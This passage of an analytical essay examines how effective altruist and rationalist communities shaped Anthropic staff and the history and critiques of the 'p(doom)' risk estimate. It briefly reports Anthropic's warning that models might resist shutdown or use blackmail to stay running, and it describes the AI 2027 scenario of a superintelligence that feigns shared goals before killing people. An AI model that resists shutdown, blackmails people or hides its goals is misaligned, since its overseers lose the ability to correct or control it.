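The first two rounds raised $704 million in total. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, puts the company's total fundraising at $141 billion. The first two rounds were about half of one per cent of that, but they came when Anthropic had no product on sale. Donors who feared advanced AI chose to back a team that seemed to share their concern, though they also stood to make money. A kind of selection for that concern was therefore under way before Anthropic had hired most of its staff.

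### People who came from the movement

Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* has the fullest inventory of personal ties to effective altruism. Ben Mann, a co-founder, published a blog post in 2019 titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have signed the Giving What We Can pledge, as has Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the document describing how Claude should behave. All seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth.

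Other employees had worked for rationalist or effective altruist organisations. Holden Karnofsky, who married Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. Evan Hubinger came from MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, and Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, came from Open Philanthropy.

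Effective altruists have also helped govern the company. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose some of the company's directors. Past trustees include the heads of the Centre for Effective Altruism and of Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell has long supported. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he doubts that it works as a safety body at all.

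Some of these ties are better evidence than others of what a person thinks about AI. The pledge doesn't mention AI, and a person can sign it because they care about malaria. Carlsmith's history is much stronger evidence. While at Open Philanthropy, he wrote a long report on whether AI systems would seek power and estimated the chance of a resulting catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. He raised this to more than 10% in 2022, years before he joined Anthropic, so his job there did not produce his estimate.

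### The company's own account

Anthropic's leaders say they do not belong to the effective altruism movement. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) collects several of these statements. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Askell said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization", and Dario Amodei has told interviewers he is not a member. *Effective Altruism*, an AFP report in The Standard, accepts his denial but describes his personal and professional circle as entwined with the movement.

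The founders also have an explanation for their concern that doesn't depend on effective altruism. In 2020, while they were still at OpenAI, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Dario Amodei and others published measurements of how language models improve as developers enlarge them. They found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly with size, roughly as

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here L is the error in predicting the next piece of text, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and N_c is a constant. Making the model ten times bigger cuts the error by about 16% (10^(−0.076) ≈ 0.84), provided the data and computing power keep up. The pattern held over many orders of magnitude. Anyone who believed it would continue had a reason to expect very capable systems fairly soon, whether or not they had read LessWrong.

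The scaling curve is a good example of common evidence, but it supports only part of the argument for catastrophe. It shows that bigger models predict text better, not that a very capable model will have harmful goals or that people will fail to stop it. Many researchers outside the two communities accepted the trend without concluding that AI might kill everyone. The founders needed another reason to reach that conclusion, and the communities' arguments were the obvious source.

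Anthropic now tells investors about the danger too. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warned that models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to stay in operation. Mowshowitz, who writes often about AI risk and takes it very seriously, thought the company was playing down the danger because the filing mentions existential risk briefly and in the passive voice. The filing could overstate or understate the company's concern, since companies list remote risks to protect themselves from lawsuits but also want people to buy the shares. It is therefore a poor guide to what anyone at Anthropic privately expects.

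### Amodei's 25%

Dario Amodei has been more specific in interviews. On an October 2023 podcast, he said the chance that something would go catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" might be between 10% and 25%. At an Axios event in September 2025, he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%.

People often quote the 25% as his p(doom), but in 2023 he was explicitly adding together several dangers, including models that go wrong by themselves, misuse by people or states, and conflicts that AI might provoke. He hadn't defined the event as extinction or permanent loss of control. Someone who agreed with him about every danger could therefore give a much lower number when asked only about an AI takeover. If, for example, 10 of his 25 points came from AI systems acting against people's wishes and the rest from misuse and war, that person would answer 10%, and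 the two would seem to disagree.

He also hasn't published a calculation or said how far other people's views affect his own. His estimate moved only slightly, from a range of 10–25% to the upper end of that range, over two years in which AI systems improved enormously. He may have expected the improvement, in which case he had little reason to revise. But we can't tell from his estimate whether it came from watching models, from talking to Karnofsky, or from a mixture of the two that he couldn't separate himself.

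### How worried the staff are

Outsiders have difficulty learning how worried Anthropic's employees are. Texas Public Radio (2026) carried an interview with Gideon Lewis-Kraus, a journalist who spent months inside the company investigating what Claude can do and how well its makers understand it. The interviewer called Anthropic one of the most secretive AI firms in the world.

Employees have sometimes spoken up on their own. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a public warning, two of the company's safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed his account, which Benton called "broadly accurate", according to Fortune (2026). Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%.

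These statements show that some people who know the systems well are seriously worried, but they are much weaker evidence of how common that worry is. An engineer who puts the risk at 0.5% has no reason to announce it during a public dispute, and one who puts it at 40% but likes the job may keep quiet too. The people who spoke were also safety researchers, whose job is largely to worry about what could go wrong.

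### From a web forum to a job

Many of these people reached AI companies by a similar route. It typically begins with perhaps an essay on LessWrong or an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. 80,000 Hours also offers free one-to-one calls with an adviser and runs a job board that includes vacancies at AI companies. A student looking for a way to do good can come away with a list of AI safety jobs to aim for.

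The next step is often a course, such as those run by university groups and BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches online. Participants read a set list of texts about AI risk and discuss them every week in small classes with a facilitator. They learn the field's vocabulary and how its established researchers divide the problem. A shared framework can therefore spread without anyone telling newcomers what probability to believe.

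Some then apply for a fellowship. The best known is MATS, a research programme that began in 2021 and pairs each participant with an experienced mentor for a few months. Hubinger was an early mentor, and others have come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A fellow therefore spends the programme on research that someone at a possible employer helped choose, and leaves with a reference from that person. Grants from Open Philanthropy and smaller funds have paid people to retrain or do independent research while they look for a permanent job.

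The route bypasses much of the usual academic path. Transformer argues that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, safety researchers avoided some of academia's problems and perhaps gave up some of its strengths. A talented 22-year-old can be doing safety research within a year and without a doctorate, but may never have had to defend the basic argument to a supervisor who thought it was silly.

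In February 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. Transformer found that this was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. The group was a small share of Anthropic's thousands of employees, but the inclusion of recruiters suggests that the company expected to find people it wanted to hire.

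By their own reasoning, effective altruists should recruit others. Someone who believes AI safety is the world's most important problem can roughly double their contribution by persuading an equally able friend to work on it. Effective altruists deliberately recruited on this basis from the beginning, and they succeeded. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that many of them have gravitated to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believe AI could do both enormous good and enormous harm.

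An exact count of the fellows and advisees who join each company would be useful but hard to interpret. It would omit someone who read LessWrong for ten years and then applied with an ordinary computer science degree, and it would include someone Anthropic would have hired without MATS. For explaining shared estimates of catastrophic risk, a more relevant figure is the proportion of a company's staff who had absorbed the communities' arguments before they applied.

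### The community as a producer of knowledge

Ahmed and colleagues examine this whole system in their 2024 study of the AI safety community, published in *First Monday*. They use the sociological idea of an epistemic culture, meaning the habits and institutions through which a group produces claims and decides which ones to trust. They describe where the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety came from, and examine four places where the community's members put them into practice.

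Online community-building includes forums and career advice, which bring in newcomers and give them something to do. Members who forecast AI turn beliefs about the future into dates and probabilities that others can quote. Research papers present the problems that concern the community in a form that engineers and policymakers recognise. Prize competitions pay people to work on questions the sponsors choose.

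In 2022, FTX's charitable fund, the Future Fund, publicly estimated a 15% chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI if AGI arrived by 2070. It held a competition offering up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change this estimate. This was an unusually open way to invite criticism, and the fund was willing to pay for arguments that the risk was much lower. But it also asked every entrant to start from the fund's question and estimate.

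Ahmed and colleagues conclude that these activities reinforce one another and sustain the community. Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, adds in an abstract for a talk on the research that members have spread through the technology industry, academia and policy organisations, which ensures that they continue to shape the global discussion. The researchers think outsiders need to understand how the community connects its moral convictions to its factual claims before they can evaluate those claims.

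The study is good evidence that a connected system exists and that people can move between its parts, but weak evidence about why any particular employee puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. Ahmed and colleagues didn't measure anyone's estimate before and after they entered the community. They also chose not to study the parallel communities that work on AI's present-day harms in depth, so there is no comparison group. Mainstream machine-learning researchers also have an epistemic culture, with its own conferences, fashions and prizes, and it could just as easily make people too relaxed about the risk.

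### Selection on the way in, influence afterwards

People drop out at each stage of this career path, and sceptics are the most likely to leave, since few of them would spend a summer on a safety fellowship or take a grant to retrain. A survey of Anthropic's safety teams could therefore find high estimates of catastrophic risk even if no one at the company had persuaded them that the risk was high.

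Selection also removes some of the people with the highest estimates of risk. Yudkowsky and many of his colleagues think that nobody should be building such systems, and people who agree with them tend not to apply. Coxon left a job at Anthropic. Employees there have usually concluded that the danger is serious but that it is acceptable to help build the technology. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 95% will find the second conclusion hard to reach. Carlsmith wasn't confident that Anthropic was the best place for him, but thought it plausible enough to find out, partly because he could help design Claude's character. The range of estimates among staff may therefore be narrower than in the communities they came from, and agreement inside the company would partly reflect who was willing to work there.

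Social influence after hiring may also affect employees' estimates, as well as selection. In a LessWrong post that Transformer quotes, Karnofsky acknowledged that many Anthropic employees have close social ties to other people in AI safety. An employee can therefore discuss the risk with people from the same circle both at work and socially. If they all know one another's estimates, a person who says 3% will have to explain themselves much more often than a person who says 20%. This might lead them to a better-considered estimate, or they might raise it just because they are tired of explaining.

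Employees also have evidence that outsiders lack. They see models before release, watch tests go wrong, and hear about failures that the press never reports. A rise in someone's estimate after joining could be a sensible response to that evidence. Financial interests push estimates down, because people who own shares in the company have a strong reason to believe that it can manage the danger. In March 2026 Transformer valued the 80% pledges at about $5.4 billion for each founder.

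Even the outside experts who check the companies' work don't provide an entirely independent opinion. Transformer points out that many of the organisations that monitor Anthropic employ people who share the outlook of its staff. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives. This policy protects METR from a financial conflict of interest, but it doesn't remove the influence of the courses its researchers took or the friends they made before they were hired.

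Anthropic could distinguish between these explanations better than any outsider. It could ask new employees for their estimates on their first day and again a year later, and ask the same questions of people who turned down an offer or resigned. A high average on the first day would point to selection. A rise over the year would point to influence or new evidence, and researchers could learn more by asking people what had changed their minds. It would be important to include those who left, because the average could otherwise change just because certain people had gone.

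### A label that people have reasons to drop

Before researchers can tell whether the communities affected an employee's estimate, they have to find out whether the employee was ever part of them. Asking is the simplest method, but it has become much less reliable.

FTX's collapse in 2022 embarrassed effective altruism because Bankman-Fried had been the movement's best-known champion. Political attacks followed. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that would suit it. In September 2026 a Defense Department account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported the post and an under secretary's complaint that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump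 administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, described the post as part of a wider government effort to present effective altruists as the enemy.

A week later, a political adviser to President Trump was circulating a memo on the same theme in the White House. In the memo, a copy of which Curi and Caputo obtained, the adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who had built the movement's network. By then, AI executives had obvious commercial reasons not to call themselves effective altruists, whatever they thought of the philosophy.

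People can stop calling themselves effective altruists without changing anything else. According to Gizmodo, citing a *Financial Times* report, donations through Giving What We Can rose from $1.2 billion in 2024 to about $2 billion in 2025. Its chief executive admitted to "a hit from FTX" but said the organisation had more than recovered. Fear of AI also hasn't acquired the bad reputation that the movement's name has. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

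A small example shows what this does to a survey. Imagine 100 employees, of whom 40 have spent years around the two communities and give an average estimate of 30%, while the other 60 average 10%. The real difference between the groups is 20 points. Now suppose only 10 of the 40 still call themselves effective altruists, and that these 10 are typical of the group. A researcher who sorts people by label will compare those 10 with 90 others, whose average is

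(30 × 30% + 60 × 10%) / 90 ≈ 17%

The difference has shrunk to about 13 points, and the researcher will also believe that a tenth of the staff had contact with the movement when four tenths did. The researcher can also overstate the difference if the people who keep the label are unusual. If the 10 who keep it give an average estimate of 60% and the 30 who dropped it average 20%, the researcher will find a difference of nearly 47 points.

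Counting people by their ties to effective altruism instead of by labels includes too many. The adviser's memo places Dario Amodei at the foundation of the movement, though MacAskill, Ord, Karnofsky and others started its main organisations. By the same standard, anyone with an investor who donates to the movement or a brother-in-law who belongs to it would count as a member. That would include people who disagree with the movement about nearly everything, including AI.

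Researchers would do better to ask about specific experiences and when they happened. An employee who won't accept the label "effective altruist" may still say whether they read LessWrong before 2020, took advice from 80,000 Hours or held a MATS fellowship, and how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was at the time.

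## The number called p(doom), from a 2009 joke to September 2026

Shane Legg's "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and Dario Amodei's 25% are examples of a practice that the rationalists developed on much more ordinary questions. They taught one another to state beliefs as probabilities, partly so they could later check how good their judgment had been. They went on to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe in the same way, although they had no way to check those estimates.

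### Learning to put numbers on beliefs

The method Yudkowsky taught in the Sequences requires at least rough numbers, because a person must have a prior before they can adjust it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who wrote Overcoming Bias with Yudkowsky in its early years, gave the rationalists another reason to use numbers. He had promoted prediction markets since around 1990. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay, for example, a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests that traders put the chance near 30%. Hanson thought people reason more honestly when they stand to lose money, and rationalists began offering each other bets when they disagreed.

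They also practised calibration. If you are well calibrated, about 70% of the things you call 70% likely turn out to be true. In surveys, LessWrong readers answered factual questions and said how sure they were of their answers, which let them see how often they had been too confident.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave this habit scientific backing. From 2011 he helped lead a team of volunteers in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence agency sponsored, and he called the most accurate of them superforecasters. The usual measure in such contests is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

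(f − o)²

Here f is the forecast, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Someone who said 10% scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. In 2015 the physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin started Metaculus, a website where anybody can make forecasts and build a record.

Forecasters learn from their scores only when the questions resolve, and if humans went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Any forecast of extinction that does get scored will therefore be one where extinction didn't happen, so a person who said 0% will score better than one who said 10%, regardless of who had better reasons.

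Bets have the same problem, because someone who bets on doom can't collect if they win. The economist Bryan Caplan got round this in 2017 by paying Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky gains on average only if the chance of doom by then is above 50%. But he joked that he was trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets, so the bet is a poor guide to what he believed.

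### Kokotajlo at OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo took the forecasting habit from LessWrong to OpenAI, which hired him in 2022 to work on governance. In August 2021 he had posted a year-by-year forecast of AI development up to 2026 on LessWrong. The AI Futures Project, which he later founded, credits that post with foreseeing $100 million training runs and American controls on chip exports more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

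He left in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this put at risk shares that made up most of his family's wealth. That June he told *The New York Times* that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity, and by April 2025 his estimate was 70% to 80%.

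Kokotajlo already had his forecasting method when he joined OpenAI, and he had argued about AI on LessWrong for years, so his case looks more like selection than influence from colleagues. His successful forecasts make him worth listening to on how fast the technology will develop. They are weaker evidence for his p(doom) of 70%, because someone can foresee the price of a training run without knowing whether the resulting system will try to disempower people.

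In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, a superintelligent system appears to share human goals until mid-2030 and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker notes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) that 2027 was only the year the forecasters thought most likely, and that their median dates were somewhat later. A reader who saw only the title could easily have missed this distinction. Someone can give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other single year, and still be 85% sure that the event will not come that year.

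### Tim Tyler and p(DOOM)

The term p(doom) probably comes from Tim Tyler, a programmer who says he began using it around 2009. Its earliest known use is a comment he left on LessWrong on 25 May 2009. Writing in *The New York Times* in December 2023, Kevin Roose also traced the term to LessWrong.

Tyler used the term to mock the people who would later adopt it. In a 2010 argument about Yudkowsky's institute, he advised anybody interested in "p(DOOM)" not to ask an organisation that wanted their money to save the world. He also predicted a selection bias, since the people most convinced of a high p(DOOM) would be the most likely to get involved. One of the institute's defenders replied that its staff could earn five times as much elsewhere. This was a reasonable answer to the charge of greed, but it somewhat supported his prediction about selection, because people who take a large pay cut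 out of fear of AI are the people he expected to find there.

The term then seems to have almost vanished for a decade. A LessWrong user who searched for early examples found nothing between Tyler's 2010 comment and late 2021, when the alignment researcher Rohin Shah used it in a discussion with MIRI. Shah may have reinvented it, or people may have been using it in private.

Many people assume that Yudkowsky coined it, and he did write something that probably helped it spread. On April Fools' Day 2022 he published a bleak post proposing that people measure their work by how much it raised humanity's log-odds of survival. The log-odds of a probability p are

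log(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, going from a 1% to a 2% chance of survival is about as big a step as going from 33% to 50%, because each roughly doubles the odds. People who thought survival unlikely could therefore still see their work as worthwhile. One LessWrong user later told Yudkowsky that p(doom) was a predictable outgrowth of this post. Yudkowsky answered that he had written about changes in the odds and had never given an absolute number.

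The term reached the public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March and prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about AI. Journalists started asking people for their estimates. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave about 15%. In 2024 the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its new record label p(doom).

The spread of the term made new estimates weaker evidence. When Legg answered his questionnaire in 2011, he had hardly any published figures to copy. Anyone who gives a first estimate now has probably heard several famous ones, and a number like 10% is much easier to copy than someone's exact degree of worry.

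### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, brought p(doom) to a far bigger audience when he resigned from Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that his post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" had drawn more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then backed him publicly, writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence.

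Many people read Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or a way to advertise Anthropic's power just before it sold shares to the public. Politicians also paid attention, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for other senators on AI's dangers.

Axios attributed the shock to a difference in how AI laboratories and the public understand such numbers. Inside a laboratory, 10% can express enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but in ordinary life almost nobody would accept those odds from a plane or a drug. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

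This explanation excuses the insiders too easily, because a 10% risk estimated from ignorance is as large as a 10% risk estimated from crash records. Suppose one urn holds ten balls, exactly one of them black. A second urn also holds ten balls, and you are 90% sure that none are black and 10% sure that all are. The chance of drawing a black ball is 10% from either urn, so if a black ball means death, you should be equally reluctant to draw from both. The difference is that you have good reason to look inside the second urn first, since one look would tell you whether it was safe.

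People who found Hubinger's number alarming had understood him, but they could more easily have been mistaken about how he arrived at it. He had no data comparable to the counts of flights and crashes that aviation authorities use to calculate accident rates.

### Six answers from one person

A listener also needs to know what event a number refers to. Suppose a researcher believes the following:

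- There is a 40% chance that somebody builds superintelligent AI by 2036, and an 80% chance by 2100.
- If somebody builds it, there is a 30% chance that people permanently lose control of their future soon afterwards.
- If they lose control, there is a 40% chance that everyone dies.

For simplicity, this example assumes that AI causes extinction only after people have lost control. The chance of extinction by 2036 is then 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4, or just under 5%. The other answers are calculated the same way.

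| | Extinction | Extinction or permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 5% | 12% |
| By 2100 | 10% | 24% |
| If somebody builds superintelligence | 12% | 30% |

All six figures are honest answers to "what is your p(doom)?", but the largest is six times the smallest. A journalist who heard 5% one week and 30% the next might report that the researcher had become much more alarmed.

Paul Christiano gave several such answers at once in 2023. He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%. He gave about 20% each for mass human death and an AI takeover, which partly overlap. *The Independent* used the 50% figure in its headline.

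People define doom in very different ways. The podcaster Lex Fridman reportedly uses p(doom) to mean the chance that AI ever kills us. A LessWrong writer has met people who expect AI to kill nearly everyone but put their p(doom) at about zero, because they think it would keep a few thousand humans alive for study.

The figures Axios set beside Hubinger's also describe different events. Amodei's 25% was for things going really badly, with no date attached. Hubinger's figure of over 10% was for extinction within a decade, the question in the top left corner of the table, where the researcher's number was smallest. Extinction within a decade is one way for things to go really badly, so a person's estimate for the broader outcome must be at least as high, and is usually higher. Hubinger may therefore be more worried than Amodei, although his number looks lower.

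A person's all-things-considered figure can also differ from their independent one, as Hinton's does. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one forecaster gives 17.42% as the all-things-considered figure and 42.22% as the independent one. Both had risen over the previous year. New evidence explained a modest part of the rise, but most of it came from the forecaster deciding that an earlier method of adjusting the estimate was completely wrong and had lowered it by more than a factor of ten.

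The forecaster's model includes eleven claims in the argument for doom. If all eleven had to be true and were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 92.5% to produce 42%. Lowering each to 87.5%, a change few people could defend or dispute, reduces the product to 23%. The digits after the decimal point carry no information at that level of uncertainty.

### Complaints from inside the community

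Isaac King, a LessWrong user, argued at the start of 2024 that people worried about AI should stop using the term p(doom). He thought it was ambiguous and also unpersuasive, because most people find it odd to put a probability on a one-off event and odd to think that AI might kill everyone, and are likely to reject both ideas if they meet them together. King preferred plain sentences such as "it's risky". He also complained that people had begun to use a high number as a sign of group membership.

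Yudkowsky dislikes the number too. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post, reproduces a thread in which he says he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up dates for AGI at parties, and they then invented p(doom) and traded that instead. He says that in practice people use the number as "some sort of weird astrological sign". He objects that the risk depends on what people do, so a useful figure would be conditional on some course of action. He also thinks most people lack the calibration training needed to state such a number meaningfully, and he doesn't force his own intuitions into one.

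Another of his objections is that people with the same number can have very different models of the world. The researcher in the table gets a 12% chance of losing control by 2036 by multiplying a 40% chance of superintelligence by a 30% chance of disaster if it arrives. A colleague who gives it only a 15% chance of arriving, but an 80% chance of disaster if it does, also gets 12%, so a survey would record the same answer for both. The first might put money into making the systems safer, while the second might want nobody to build them.

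Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction than for their p(doom). Several readers found his question harder to answer. One asked whose policy he meant, and another pointed out that any policy leaves some chance of extinction, so answering still requires a probability.

The same discussion contains some evidence of how social influence shapes people's estimates. One commenter disliked that people with high estimates advise ignoring people with low ones, and vice versa. If people follow this advice, each group loses its dissenters and becomes more uniform without anyone learning anything. The post's author thought it reasonable for people who won't study the arguments to defer to a rough consensus of people they trust, but "pretty silly" to defer to mainstream AI experts, many of whom had clearly paid the arguments little attention. A newcomer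 who follows the author's advice will end up with a number close to the community's.

Some researchers refuse to answer. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, told an interviewer that he wasn't particularly confident in his answer and that the custom of asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are.

### "A facade of quantification"

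Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the most detailed criticism from outside. They published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in July 2024 and reissued it in October 2026 because they thought p(doom) was influencing public debate more than ever. In the new preface, they say the main effect of p(doom) is to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

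Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. One is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anybody can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

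Narayanan and Kapoor quote Tetlock, who is more optimistic about forecasting unusual events. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster could look at failed negotiations in general, or at countries that had withdrawn from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this works for some political events, but say that human extinction from AI is far less like any past event.

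A forecaster can also calculate a risk from a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroids because they understand how asteroids move and have records of past impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI systems and the people around them will behave. That leaves personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing a judgment as a percentage doesn't give it authority.

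Their conclusion applies to governments, which owe people a justification for restricting what they may do. They don't object to companies or researchers using such forecasts privately, and Narayanan advises a long-running survey of expert forecasts about AI. But if a government banned the open release of powerful models because of a 10% risk, the people who lost access could ask where the 10% came from, and officials could offer only the opinions of forecasters.

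Aryeh Englander, a reader of the original essay, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say confidently that restrictions are unnecessary either. A government that does nothing is also acting on a view of the danger, though it rarely has to state it. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a risk we can't calculate as a low one. But it doesn't support any particular estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer that governments should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

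Often a decision depends only on whether the risk is above some threshold. If a government would delay a powerful model when the risk was above 2%, officials wouldn't need to know whether the true figure was 8% or 30%, but they would still need some reason to think it was above 2%. Someone who finds the standard argument for disaster fairly convincing will think they have such a reason, while someone who thinks the argument fails at an early step will not. Comparing their percentages won't bring them closer to agreement.

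### Pinker, Alexander and the defence of stating a number

Pinker expressed doubts about AI doom in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In autumn 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate for money. Pinker declined, and they exchanged long open letters instead. Pinker ridiculed Alexander's estimate of a one-in-five to one-in-three chance that AI will wipe out humanity. He observed that this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028, and complained that Alexander gave no dates.

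The criticism about the lack of dates is fair, for the reasons in the table. But Pinker could make the comparison with Rubio only because Alexander had stated a range and traders on a prediction market had put a price on the nomination. If Alexander had instead written that he was "quite worried", Pinker would have had much less to attack.

Pinker and Alexander disagree mainly about the nature of intelligence, a question that comes before any percentage. Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that engineers can keep increasing, because every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. In his reply, Alexander points out that GPT-6 is better than GPT-2 at everything, and that models that improve at translation also tend to improve at sonnets and forecasting. He sees no compelling reason for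 progress to stop just short of human ability. This is a strong argument that very capable systems are coming, but it doesn't establish a p(doom) of one in five, which also depends on what goals those systems would have and whether people could stop them.

Defenders of numerical estimates often point out that words convey probability badly. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped write the report, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an invasion. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

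AI researchers also describe risk in vague phrases. Chivers quotes Christiano warning in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A reader could take that to mean 0.5% or 30%. His estimate of 4% for the next year is far more informative, even if he would happily have said 3% or 6%. Stating several numbers also lets other people check whether they are consistent.

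Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, asks his guests for their p(doom), though he reckons the answer may give him only about one bit of information, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question. He considers that bit valuable because more than a third of his guests answer below 10% or above 90%. He found a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball much clearer once Tegmark had said over 90% and Ball under 0.1%.

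A p(doom) estimate seems useful for separating people who think catastrophe is a real possibility from those who think it is negligible, and it can reveal a huge disagreement that politer language would hide. It is much less useful for distinguishing someone at 10% from someone at 20%, particularly when neither has said which outcome they mean or by what date.

### What 241 language models answered

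By late 2026 the same few figures had appeared so often in articles and surveys that researchers could look for them in the output of AI systems, which learn from public text. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers how likely it is that progress in AI will wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The wording came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model had to give a probability, a 90% interval around it, a short explanation and the most likely main cause from a list of four. Kauk asked every model five times at each reasoning level it offered.

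The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 1,321 human researchers who had answered the same question disagreed far more. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The standard deviation was 23.0 percentage points for the humans and 4.6 for the models.

Newer models' estimates were closer together than those of older models, but no higher. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. In Kauk's statistical model, a typical estimate is 7.0% for the cheapest systems and 13.2% for the most expensive. Extra reasoning hardly changed the estimates, though it raised the upper end of the intervals. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, so such estimates aren't limited to companies with many effective altruists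 on staff.

Kauk does not treat these answers as independent judgments, and they do not amount to 241 additional estimates in support of 10%. The models learned from much of the same text, quite possibly including the survey question and its published results. They mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. The way developers train models to answer may also make them avoid extreme figures.

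The models' typical answer is neither the survey's median nor its mean, so they were not simply repeating its best-known result. Their answers may blend many sources, including prominent people who give 10% or a range that starts there. That would fit the idea that 10% has become a conventional figure that expresses worry but not hysteria. In addition, 88% of the models' answers gave loss of control over AI as the main cause, ahead of competition between developers, organisational failures and malicious use. If the models learned a conventional number from public text, they may also have learned the rationalists' way of dividing up the problem.

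But Kauk asked about only one danger. Without answers about, say, an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, we can't tell whether the models give 10% because people writing about AI do, or because they tend to give 10% for any frightening event that has never happened. He also used a single prompt in English. He suggests testing whether the answers persist when developers withhold published estimates from training, which would show how much the models depend on those estimates.

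Even a clear result from that test would apply to the models, not to the people who build them. A researcher can read the same articles and reject the figure, and the wide spread of answers in the 2023 survey suggests many did.

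## What machine-learning researchers outside the communities estimate

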